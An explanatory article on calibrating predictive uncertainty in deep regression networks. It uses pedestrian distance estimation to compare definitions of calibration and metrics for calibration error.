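# Calibration of Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Regression, and the Safety Problem of Overconfident Outliers

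## What does a regression network say about its own uncertainty?

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other data. The number might be the distance to an object in a camera image, the right dose of a drug, or the volume of a tumour. A deep regression network is a neural network with many layers that does this task. The simplest kind outputs one number per input, with no indication of how far off that number might be. Many networks now also output a spread, which is their predictive uncertainty. Calibration is, loosely, the agreement between a network's spreads and its errors.

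Suppose a car's camera detects a pedestrian, and a network estimates the distance as 30 m with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. *TrackFlow* (2023), a system that tracks several people through a video, contains a network that outputs an expected distance μ and a variance σ² for each pedestrian. If we read these outputs as a Gaussian (the bell curve), they give a probability for every range of distances. Under the Gaussian in our example, the pedestrian is between 29.5 and 30.5 m away with probability 68%, between about 29 and 31 m with probability 95%, and almost certainly no nearer than 27 m. The whole curve is the predictive distribution. A range that contains a chosen share of its probability, such as 29 to 31 m for 95%, is a prediction interval.

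Suppose someone now measures the true distance y. The useful quantity is the error in units of the predicted spread, the normalised residual:

r = (y − μ)/σ

A true distance of 30.4 m gives r = 0.8, which is unremarkable. A true distance of 29 m gives r = −2, which is only weak evidence against the predicted Gaussian, because a network with a correct σ produces |r| ≥ 2 about once in 22 cases. A true distance of 27 m gives r = −6. Under the Gaussian, an error at least that large occurs about twice in a billion cases, so a single one is strong evidence that the predicted Gaussian was wrong.

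A network is overconfident when it predicts a smaller spread than its errors warrant. It can be overconfident on average over all the pedestrians it handles, or only for some of them. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of whether they are correct. A network that output σ = 10 m for every pedestrian would seldom be overconfident, but it would be useless for deciding when to brake.

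If a network estimates a person's distance from apparent height alone, σ = 0.5 m at 30 m is too small, however good its training was. In a single camera's image, a tall person far away and a short person close by can fill the same number of pixels. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) gives the error from assuming everyone has the average height as the true distance times |1 − h_mean/h|, where h is the person's real height. For a 185 cm man at 30 m, assuming a height of 171.5 cm gives an estimate of 27.8 m. With the paper's figures for European adults (means of 178 cm for men and 165 cm for women, each with a standard deviation of about 7 cm), the average error at 30 m is roughly 1.4 m.

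Bertoni and colleagues also built a network for the task, which takes the joint positions that a pose detector finds in the image and outputs a distance μ and a spread b. They used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. On validation images from KITTI, a driving dataset, the interval μ ± b contained the true distance for 68% of pedestrians. A Laplace distribution puts about 63% of its probability there, so the intervals were slightly wide if anything. Another of their counts is more relevant to safety. Of 1,932 detected pedestrians, 48% stood nearer than the predicted distance, which is the direction of error that leads to collisions. For 89% of those, the true distance still fell inside the predicted interval. The other 11%, about 100 people, were closer to the car than the near end of their interval. The percentage doesn't measure how far outside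 the interval they stood, so it doesn't distinguish a miss of ten centimetres from one of ten metres.

### Noise and ignorance

Human height is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the data. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which model is right and can be removed with enough data. In their example of aleatoric uncertainty, which also comes from distance estimation, a model should estimate depth confidently from an image full of texture and converging lines, but not from an image of a blank wall. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a more extreme example, a black box that reflects no light, whose depth cannot be determined from the image at all.

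Epistemic uncertainty has a different origin. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well, and they can disagree on an image unlike any of those. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, write the predictive distribution so that both parts are visible:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

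Here x is the input, D the training data and θ the weights. The first factor describes the spread that would remain even if we knew the right weights. The second describes how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it or leaves part of it out.

The border between the two kinds is softer than the definitions suggest. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, noise that no further data of the same sort would remove can shrink once somebody measures an additional feature. For the pedestrian, that could be a second camera. In the KITTI comparison by Bertoni and colleagues, a two-camera system had an average error of 0.63 m on the easiest pedestrians, against 0.86 to 0.94 m for their single-camera network. (On the hardest ones the order reversed, so the extra feature is no cure-all.)

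The other half of the definition, that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, also has exceptions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two situations, A and B. All the training data come from A, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden switch fixes the label in B and has no effect in A. The uncertainty about B comes from ignorance of the switch, which a single example from B would remove but no amount of data from A can reduce. The construction is artificial, since real situations nearly always share something, but it suggests that another million images of adults in daylight may not reduce a network's uncertainty about children at dusk.

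In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to refer to more distinct quantities than two words can distinguish. That seems right, though the terms are still useful for sorting the causes of uncertainty, as long as nobody treats either one as directly measurable.

Nobody can observe the total uncertainty directly either. The pedestrian stands at one distance, so the measurement yields one error. If that error is 0.4 m, a σ of 0.5 m fits it well, but so would 0.3 m or 1 m. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020) encounter this problem when designing a training method in *Wasserstein Dropout*. A dataset typically has only one target value for each input, and a variance cannot be inferred from one value. The exceptions are toy datasets, where the experimenter adds the noise and so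 knows its size. For all other datasets, judging σ requires pooling many cases, and the result depends on which cases are pooled.

### Where the spread comes from

The most direct method gives the network a second output for the variance, an idea that Sicking and colleagues credit to work from the mid-1990s. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for a Gaussian is

NLL = log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

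The second term, r²/2, penalizes errors that are large compared with σ. The first term penalizes a large σ. Without it, the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting a very large σ for every image. Leaving out the constant, an error of 3 m gives a loss of 17.3 with σ = 0.5 m and only 1.6 with σ = 3 m. For an error of 0.4 m, the smaller σ gives the lower loss, −0.4 compared with 1.1. Kendall and Gal stress that the method needs no "uncertainty labels". The network has to learn from the true distances alone which kinds of image go with large errors.

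A deep ensemble consists of several such networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five, each trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The combined variance is the average of the five predicted variances plus the variance of the five predicted means. If the networks predict means of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 m, each with σ = 0.5 m, the combined estimate is 30 m with σ = 1.5 m. Disagreement between the networks accounts for 2 m² of the 2.25 m² combined variance.

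Monte Carlo dropout measures disagreement among predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and estimate uncertainty as the variance of the outputs plus a constant for the noise. Because the noise term is the same for every input, this basic version cannot mark one image as noisier than another, so Kendall and Gal combined it with the second output described above.

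Disagreement among networks, or among dropout passes, may not directly measure ignorance. For ensembles, Young proves that in an idealised case where the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. How closely five real networks follow that idealisation is an empirical question.

The remaining method predicts quantiles directly instead of μ and σ. For a 90% interval, a network with two outputs learns the distance below which 5% of cases should fall and the distance below which 95% should fall. It trains on the pinball loss, which *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) traces to Koenker and Bassett in 1978. For the 5% output, this loss penalizes a value that is too high 19 times as heavily per metre as one that is too low. The resulting interval can be asymmetric, which suits distances,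 doses and other quantities with skewed errors. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) notes that the quantiles that matter often lie in the tails, where limited data may make the estimates poor.

### Three kinds of outlier

An outlier here is a case whose error lies far outside the range of most errors. The term covers at least three situations, and we would want a network to behave differently in each.

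Sometimes the label is wrong. Suppose the network correctly predicts that a pedestrian is 30 m away, but the dataset has matched her to a cyclist at 45 m. The prediction is fine and a human should correct the label, even though r = 30 looks like a catastrophic error. Such an example should have little influence on training, and Kendall and Gal observe that the NLL allows for this, because inputs with a large predicted σ have a smaller effect on the loss. But nothing in the loss distinguishes a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to predict.

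A rare input can produce a large error even when its label is correct. A child of 115 cm standing 20 m away takes up the same height in the image as an average adult at 29.8 m. A network that went by height alone would output 30 m, and if it also output σ = 0.5 m, then r = −20. Children are a normal part of any street, so reducing the example's influence on training would be the worst response. Given enough pictures of children, the network should learn to tell them from adults by their proportions. Until it can, its σ should be large for anyone who might be a child. Sicking and colleagues point out that critical situations are rare and therefore badly under-represented in datasets. Some individual pictures are encouraging. In *Perceiving Humans* (2020), a later work on locating pedestrians with one camera, the network assigns a larger uncertainty to a person half hidden by a van.

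When an input is unfamiliar, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data, the network has had no errors from which to learn a suitable σ, so there is little reason to trust even a wide interval. The safest response is to flag the input and leave the decision to another sensor, a cautious default such as slowing down, or a person. Kendall and Gal warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify such inputs, which is the main argument for ensembles and dropout. Gal and Ghahramani show how dropout helps, using carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. The same network with repeated dropout passes also predicted a senseless value, but with a wide spread around it. Bertoni and colleagues ran a similar test by projecting a standing pedestrian's pose onto the ground, as if the person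 were lying in the road. Their network produced an unusually wide interval that contained the true distance. This one constructed example shows that the right behaviour is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

There is no sharp boundary between rare and unfamiliar inputs. A person lying down is unfamiliar to a network that has seen no such training image, but merely rare after a few dozen. A wrong label is different because it is an error in the data, and it matters whether an alarming r came from such an error or from what was actually on the road.

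If the network's σ is exactly right for 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the other ten are children like the one above, the 95% intervals will contain the true distance in about 940 cases, or 94%. Most people would accept a network with that score, even though it places ten children ten metres further from the car than they are. This invented network's uncertainty estimates are right on average but badly wrong where it matters. Whether the same is true of real networks depends on how often such cases occur and whether anyone can find them before a car encounters them.

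## When is a predictive distribution calibrated?

Definitions of calibration differ mainly in which cases are pooled to judge the predicted spreads. The most widely used definition uses the whole test set.

### Quantile calibration

The cumulative distribution function F of a predictive distribution gives the predicted probability that the target is at or below a given value. Once we measure the true value y, we can compute F(y), which is called the probability integral transform. For a Gaussian prediction, it depends only on the normalised residual r. If the prediction for a pedestrian's distance has μ = 30 m and σ = 0.5 m, a true distance of 30.4 m gives F(y) = 0.79, 29 m gives 0.023, and 27 m gives about 10⁻⁹.

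If the predictive distributions are right, F(y) is below 0.1 in 10% of cases, below 0.5 in half of them, and so on. In other words, it is uniform between 0 and 1. Quantile calibration is the requirement that this holds over all cases together:

P(F_X(Y) ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Here F_X is the function the model outputs for input X, and the probability is over randomly drawn cases. Equivalently, a share p of the true values lies below the predicted p-quantile. The interval between any two predicted quantiles then has the right coverage. For example, 90% of the true values lie between the 5% and 95% quantiles. For Gaussian predictions, this means that r follows a standard normal distribution over the test set.

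The idea comes from forecasting. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) traces it to a 1984 proposal by the statistician A. P. Dawid, which Diebold and colleagues popularised in 1998 by plotting histograms of F(y). Gneiting and two co-authors studied it in 2007 under the name "probabilistic calibration". *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) then applied it to deep networks. Here "quantile calibration" has this weaker meaning, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses the term for a stricter condition, which has to hold separately among cases with the same predicted quantile.

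A model that output the correct distribution for every input would be quantile calibrated, so a clear failure is always evidence against a model, while passing is much weaker evidence in its favor. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, call quantile calibration necessary but not sufficient.

### A calibrated forecaster that ignores visibility

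Suppose half of all pedestrians are in full view, and their true distances are normally distributed around the predicted distance μ with a standard deviation of 1 m. The other half are partly hidden, and their distances have a standard deviation of 3 m. A forecaster (any model that outputs predictive distributions) gets μ right for every pedestrian but ignores visibility. It outputs an equal mixture of the two normal distributions around each μ.

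The forecaster's 90% interval is about μ ± 3.85 m. It contains the true distance for 99.99% of pedestrians in full view and 80% of partly hidden ones, which averages to 90%. Coverage also averages to the stated level for every other interval, because the pooled distribution is the distribution of all the errors together. The forecaster is therefore exactly quantile calibrated. Yet 10% of partly hidden pedestrians stand more than 3.85 m nearer than predicted, twice the 5% that the interval implies.

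Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge the more extreme case of a forecast that ignores the input and always outputs the overall distribution of targets, which is calibrated but of little use. They therefore ask for sharpness as well. In our example, sharpness does favour a better forecaster, one that accounts for visibility and outputs ±1.64 m for people in full view and ±4.93 m for partly hidden people, an average of 3.29 m instead of 3.85 m. But all of the gain comes from the people in full view. For the partly hidden people, who are the safety problem, the correct interval is wider than the pooled one, so an average sharpness score can improve while the intervals that matter most get worse.

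Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, note that a calibrated forecaster's median could be too high for every man and too low for every woman, or the reverse. The height problem from the previous section gives a milder example. Suppose a forecaster estimates distance from apparent height alone and bases its spread on the pooled heights of adults. F(y) is then the person's height rank among all adults, which is uniformly distributed, so the forecaster is quantile calibrated. But with the European height figures given earlier, about 82% of women and 18% of men stand nearer than the predicted median distance.

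### Random uncertainties can pass

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) make a stronger objection in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They show that predicted spreads can satisfy the definition even when they are random noise unrelated to the input.

In their counterexample, the target follows a standard normal distribution. For each case, the network predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no variance. The prediction is correctly centred on zero, but its width is |z|, where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. F(y) depends only on the ratio y/|z|. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and by symmetry so does y/|z|, so F(y) is exactly uniform.

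The resulting 90% interval is about ±6.3|z|. In roughly 8% of cases, |z| is below 0.1 and the interval contains the true value less than half the time. When |z| is larger, the intervals are wide enough to bring overall coverage up to 90%. Levi and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution for convenience, and mention that a version with Gaussian predictions also exists, though it can't be written as simply.

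Sharpness can also show that this forecaster is poor, but only if there is a better one to compare it with. The random intervals have an average half-width of about 5.0, against 1.64 for a forecaster that always outputs the correct bell curve. Someone who has only the random forecaster sees perfect coverage and intervals of varying width, as they would with a good forecaster.

Levi and colleagues also tested this on 50,000 generated examples in which the standard deviation of the noise equals the input. They trained a network to predict the target and replaced its uncertainties with random numbers. After the correction that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed, the uncertainties appeared well calibrated on the quantile check, although they still bore no relation to the noise.

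### Variance calibration

Their alternative compares cases that have the same predicted variance. A model is variance calibrated if

E[(Y − μ(X))² | σ²(X) = v] = v for every predicted variance v

Predicted variances are calibrated when, among all cases with predicted variance v, the mean squared error is v. For example, if a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m for 2,000 pedestrians, its mean squared error on them should be about 0.25 m², regardless of its errors on other pedestrians. Randomly assigned variances fail this test because cases with a small v have about the same mean squared error as cases with a large v.

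The definition uses squared errors around each prediction, not the variance of the targets, because targets with the same predicted σ can differ widely. For example, people whose distances are predicted with σ = 0.5 m may stand anywhere from 5 to 60 m away, and σ isn't meant to measure that range. Gneiting and Resin show that even a perfect forecaster fails a test that compares its predicted variance with the spread of the outcomes.

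However, the forecaster that ignores visibility passes this test, because its predicted variance for everyone is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 m², which equals its mean squared error. Levi and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend also checking how much the predicted σ varies between cases.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) raises the further objection that a larger predicted variance can compensate for a bias in the mean. Suppose a network places every pedestrian 2 m too far away, on top of noise with a standard deviation of 1 m. The mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 m², so the network is variance calibrated if it outputs σ = 2.24 m. In the paper's own example, the model outputs μ = 0 for every input and is still variance calibrated, provided its variances match the average squared targets. Quantile calibration reveals the 2 m bias, since 98% of the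 true distances lie below the predicted median.

Very different patterns of error can also have the same mean square. Suppose a network predicts σ = 1 m for 1,000 pedestrians, and its predictions are exact for 990 of them and 10 m off for the other ten. The mean squared error is 1 m², so the network is variance calibrated, even though ten cases have |r| = 10, which has almost no probability under a Gaussian prediction. According to *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022), variance calibration does guarantee quantile calibration if the predicted mean is unbiased for every input and the data are normally distributed around it. The ten bad cases violate the second condition. In general, neither notion implies the other, although Foglia and colleagues describe variance calibration as the stronger one, so it makes sense to check both.

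Foglia and colleagues' own fix is to compare only cases that share both μ and σ, and to require that their average target equals μ and their mean squared error equals σ². This rules out the constant 2 m bias, but sorting cases by two numbers instead of one leaves fewer cases in each group.

### Calibration given the whole predicted distribution

*Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) calls a model "distribution calibrated" if, among all cases for which it outputs a distribution F, the targets follow F. Statisticians call the same property auto-calibration. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) gives a weather example. On days when the forecast high is a Gaussian with a mean of 20 °C and a variance of 3, the measured highs should be roughly Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

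Distribution calibration implies quantile calibration, because if F(y) is uniform among the cases that share each forecast, it is also uniform when we pool them. The same kind of averaging shows that distribution calibration implies variance calibration. The reverse does not hold, as a counterexample from Gneiting and Resin shows. Translated to distances, a pedestrian must be in one of three neighbouring one-metre ranges, and the forecaster outputs one of three forecasts equally often, each with its probability spread evenly within each range.

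| Predicted probability (near, middle, far) | Actual probability (near, middle, far) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but F(y) is still exactly uniform over all cases. The overall shares are also right, since the forecasts put a third of pedestrians in each range on average and a third are actually there. But someone who relies on the forecast "25%, 25%, 50%" would underestimate the chance that the pedestrian is in the near range, which is 40%.

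We would like to check distribution calibration, but a regression network rarely outputs exactly the same μ and σ twice, so almost every group contains only one case. Resin and colleagues describe the property as "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression. Checking is much easier for yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecast is then a single probability, many cases share nearly the same one, and quantile and distribution calibration coincide. Intuitions about calibration from yes-or-no forecasts are therefore too optimistic for regression.

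Even distribution calibration allows large systematic errors. Foglia and colleagues prove that, in a distribution-calibrated model, the predicted variance is a sum of two parts, computed over the inputs for which the model outputs the same distribution:

σ² = average of the true variances + variance of the true means

If the pedestrians with a predicted mean of μ = 30 m fall into two equal groups, one at 28 m on average and the other at 32 m, each with a noise variance of 1 m², a calibrated model has σ² = 1 + 4 = 5 m². The 4 m² is there only because the model does not distinguish the two groups.

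The forecaster that ignores visibility also passes this test, as long as half the people at every predicted distance are partly hidden. Resin and colleagues explain why no test of this kind can detect the problem. Dawid proposed that evaluators should judge forecasts only by the forecasts and the outcomes, not by how the forecasts were made, and distribution calibration is the strongest notion of calibration that follows this principle. We have to look at the input to detect that a forecaster ignores visibility.

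### Calibration given the input

The simplest way is to choose groups in advance, such as fully visible and partly hidden people, and require quantile calibration within each. Zhao and colleagues call this group calibration. The forecaster that ignores visibility fails it, since its 90% intervals cover only 80% of the partly hidden group.

Group calibration covers only the groups that somebody thought of and can identify. Zhao and colleagues mention groups defined by features that nobody recorded, for instance for privacy reasons. Small groups are also a problem, because their observed shares fluctuate by chance. In their experiments on crime data, Zhao et al. evaluated only groups with at least 150 cases. Group calibration also does not imply distribution calibration, because predicted spreads can still be random within each group.

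A much stronger requirement, which Zhao and colleagues call adversarial group calibration, demands quantile calibration in every possible group above a certain size, including groups that an opponent picks after seeing the errors. Stronger still is individual calibration, which demands that F_x(Y) is uniform for each single input x. For an ordinary network, which always gives the same output for the same input, this means that the predictive distribution is the true distribution of the target given that input. The implications form two chains:

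- individual ⇒ every large group ⇒ groups chosen in advance (if large enough) ⇒ quantile calibration, provided the chosen groups cover all cases
- individual ⇒ distribution ⇒ quantile calibration and variance calibration

### Why nobody can verify the strongest notion

A person relying on one prediction would want individual calibration. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on finite data can establish it for an ordinary network, unless we make assumptions about the world.

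Suppose that distances are noisy given an image, and that a network passes some test with probability κ. We can construct a "frozen" world by drawing one distance for each possible image from its true distribution and always pairing the image with that distance. If no image occurs twice in the test data, the test uses each of these draws at most once. Data from a randomly drawn frozen world therefore have the same distribution as data from the noisy world, and the network passes with probability κ on average over the frozen worlds. So there is at least one frozen world in which it passes with probability κ or more.

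In that world the network's uncertainty is wrong for every image, because the correct spread is zero. For each image, F(y) is a fixed number instead of being uniformly distributed, so the average gap between stated quantile levels and observed shares is at least 25 percentage points. Any test that accepts good networks will accept this one just as often. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because such a guarantee would amount to a test.

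Almost the same argument shows that we cannot verify adversarial group calibration. In a frozen world, we can split the images by whether their fixed distance lies above or below the predicted median. One of the two groups contains at least half of all cases, and every error in that group has the same sign.

The frozen world is contrived, and one way to rule it out is to assume that similar images have similar distributions of distance. We can then pool neighbouring images to estimate the spread. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) pursues individual calibration under assumptions that it describes as mild, whereas Dheur and Ben Taieb call the assumptions needed to learn the ideal model strong. Zhao and colleagues add that smoothness assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of input features grows. This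 objection seems decisive for camera images, because two pictures rarely have nearly the same pixels and a small difference may distinguish a child from an adult.

Zhao and colleagues propose another solution, a randomised forecaster that outputs a different interval each time it processes the same image, so that the true distance falls below the predicted 10% quantile in about 10% of the draws. This makes individual calibration possible, and we can verify a sufficient condition for it with a finite dataset. But the property is weaker than it sounds, since it disappears if we average the draws, and a forecaster with enormous random intervals has it trivially. Because the 10% comes from randomness in the forecaster rather than in the street, the property is a poor substitute for knowing where this pedestrian might be when a car has to decide whether to brake.

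### Which group does the percentage describe?

Each of these definitions applies to a set of cases, which may be the whole test set, the cases with the same predicted variance or predictive distribution, or the members of a chosen group. For individual calibration, the set is hypothetical and consists of all the distances that could go with the same image. A partly hidden pedestrian belongs to many such sets at once. In the example above, the 90% intervals contain the true distance for 90% of all pedestrians and 80% of partly hidden ones, and both figures are correct. Coverage might be 50% among partly hidden children at dusk, but there may be too few of them to measure it. None of these definitions determines whether the interval for a particular pedestrian contains her true distance.

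## How is the calibration error of a regression model measured?

No finite test set satisfies any of these definitions exactly, so evaluators need a metric for the size of the deviation. The literature contains more than a dozen such metrics, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

A small invented data set helps to see why. Four pedestrians in full view have errors y − μ of 0.2, −0.2, 1.4 and −1.4 m, so their root mean squared error (RMSE) is 1 m. Four partly hidden pedestrians have errors of 1, −1, 7 and −7 m, with an RMSE of 5 m. Three forecasters output the same μ for everyone and differ only in σ:

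- The constant forecaster outputs σ = 3.61 m for all eight, which is the overall RMSE.
- The narrow forecaster outputs 0.5 m for people in full view and 2.5 m for partly hidden people, half the RMSE of each group.
- The matched forecaster outputs 1 m and 5 m. This is the one we would want in a car.

### Quantile calibration error

To test quantile calibration, Kuleshov and colleagues draw a calibration plot, also known as a reliability diagram. They compute F(y) for every test case and choose levels p₁ to pₘ, such as 10%, 20%, …, 90%. For each level pⱼ, they calculate the share p̂ⱼ of cases with F(y) ≤ pⱼ and plot it against pⱼ. If the model is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. If it is overconfident, too many true values lie in both tails, so the curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. For example, 25% of the true distances are below the narrow forecaster's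 predicted 10% quantile.

The quantile calibration error is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal:

quantile calibration error = (1/m) Σ |p̂ⱼ − pⱼ|

For the narrow forecaster, the nine gaps are 15, 5, 5, 10, 0, 10, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, which average 7.8. The constant forecaster averages 6.7 and the matched one 8.9, the worst of the three, but eight cases are too few to rank the forecasters reliably. With thousands of normally distributed errors that had the same two spreads, the averages would be about 10 for the narrow forecaster, 6 for the constant one and 0 for the matched one. Because absolute gaps can't cancel, chance makes the score positive even for a perfect model. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) analyses the same bias in a related score for classifiers and finds that it is worst for well-calibrated models.

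The score pools all cases, so it misses the same failures that quantile calibration misses. It also doesn't measure how far an outcome falls beyond a predicted quantile. A pedestrian beyond the predicted 90% quantile counts the same whether she is 10 cm or 10 m beyond it.

Kuleshov and colleagues add a separate sharpness score, the average predicted variance. It is 3.25 m² for the narrow forecaster and 13 m² for the other two, as it is for any forecaster whose average variance matches the mean squared error. The score therefore cannot separate the matched forecaster, which distinguishes the two groups, from the constant one, which doesn't.

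### Comparing predicted and actual errors in bins

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) of Levi and colleagues tests variance calibration. We sort the test cases by σ and split them into N bins with equally many cases. In each bin we compute the RMSE and the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ². The score is the average relative gap:

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j)

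Dividing by the RMV prevents the bins with the largest errors from dominating the average. With two bins, the narrow forecaster has an RMV of 0.5 m and an RMSE of 1 m in the first bin, and 2.5 m and 5 m in the second, so its ENCE is 100%. The matched forecaster scores 0. The constant forecaster also scores 0, since all its cases have the same σ and belong in one bin. Software that splits these tied cases into two bins by their order in the file could report 55% instead. To show how much σ varies, Levi and colleagues report its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is 0 for the constant forecaster and 0.71 for the other two.

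Plotting RMSE against RMV for each bin gives another reliability diagram, in which points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Levi and colleagues plotted this diagram for a network that draws boxes around objects in KITTI road images. Before any correction, the curves for all four box coordinates lay entirely above the diagonal, and their ENCE ranged from 12.6% to 25.4%.

A low ENCE is harder to interpret because the ENCE depends on the number of bins. Pernot (2023) shows in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* that the ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins, N. Each bin's RMSE fluctuates by chance, and more so in bins with fewer cases. For M test cases with Gaussian errors, this fluctuation alone gives an ENCE of about √(N/(πM)). With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE of about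 5%.

Pernot proposes computing the ENCE for many numbers of bins N, fitting a straight line against √N, and extending it to N = 0. He tried this on 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, for which an earlier paper had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The line gave about 2% at N = 0, so more than half of the reported error came from the binning. Papers use anywhere from 10 bins to far more, and Pernot advises comparing ENCE values only if the binning is identical. The formula above implies that the test sets should also be similar in size.

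### Normalised residuals

The mean squared normalised residual needs no bins:

(1/M) Σ rᵢ²

It should be 1. Larger values indicate overconfidence, and smaller values indicate that the predicted spreads are too wide. The narrow forecaster scores 4, so its σ is too small by a factor of 2, the square root of 4. The other two forecasters score 1.

This differs from checking whether the average predicted variance equals the mean squared error. Suppose a fourth forecaster swaps the groups, outputting σ = 5 m for people in full view and 1 m for partly hidden people. Its average variance is 13 m², which equals the mean squared error. But its mean squared normalised residual is 12.5, because each error is divided by its own σ. Pernot prefers normalised residuals for this reason, though he uses their variance, which ignores any constant shift.

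In the mean square, overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others. If r² averages 0.1 in half of the cases and 1.9 in the other half, the mean square is still 1. Pernot therefore also computes the variance of r within bins of similar σ.

Sicking and colleagues compare the whole distribution of r with a standard normal, using the 1-Wasserstein distance. We sort the residuals and measure how far each would have to move for the set to become standard normal. The average move is

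W = ∫₀¹ |Q(u) − Φ⁻¹(u)| du

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of the observed residuals and Φ⁻¹(u) is that of the standard normal. W is 0.86 for the narrow forecaster, 0.32 for the constant one and 0.31 for the matched one.

W has an advantage over the quantile calibration error because it has no upper limit. If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is ten times too small, the quantile calibration error with nine levels is about 20 points and W is 7.2. If every σ is a hundred times too small, the quantile calibration error increases only to 22 points, while W increases to 79. W does saturate when the predicted spreads are far too wide, approaching 0.80 as all standardized residuals approach zero.

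The choice of score can change which model looks better. Sicking and colleagues averaged their scores over 14 standard data sets. A network trained with deep evidential regression, which also predicts how uncertain its own μ and σ are, had a slightly better quantile-based score than a dropout network with learned dropout rates (0.63 compared with 0.67), but a much worse Wasserstein distance (49 compared with 0.96).

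W still pools all cases, so it cannot show whether σ is large for the right ones. Computing W from r also assumes Gaussian predictions, so a model that correctly predicted Laplace distributions would get a positive W. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) also considers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. That distance never exceeds 1, so it has the same saturation problem as the quantile calibration error.

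### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns each predictive distribution a penalty based on the true value. It is proper if outputting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty, so a forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating or hedging. Gruber (2024), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, points out that many standard training losses have this property.

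The NLL is one example. Without its constant, the average NLL over a test set is the average of log σ, which is lower for sharper forecasts, plus half the mean squared normalised residual. The constant forecaster scores 1.28 + 0.50 = 1.78, the narrow one 0.11 + 2.00 = 2.11, and the matched one 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30. The NLL therefore separates the matched forecaster from the constant one, even though their residual terms are equal.

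Accuracy also affects the NLL. A model with half the errors and half the σ on every case has the same standardized residuals, so it is equally well calibrated, but its NLL is lower by log 2, or 0.69. Converting the distances from metres to centimetres raises the NLL by 4.6. Calibration therefore can't be judged from a single NLL value, and even when two models are compared on the same test set, the lower NLL may come from more accurate predictions rather than better-calibrated spreads.

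The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

For a Gaussian prediction, with φ and Φ as the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, this becomes

CRPS = σ [ r(2Φ(r) − 1) + 2φ(r) − 1/√π ]

The CRPS has the same unit as the target. If the model outputs a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The average CRPS is 1.97 m for our constant forecaster, 1.90 m for the narrow one and 1.74 m for the matched one.

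The two proper scores therefore rank different forecasters second. The NLL squares the narrow forecaster's four residuals of ±2.8, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error in metres. Properness guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. It doesn't determine the order of two forecasters that are both wrong, as all forecasters are in practice.

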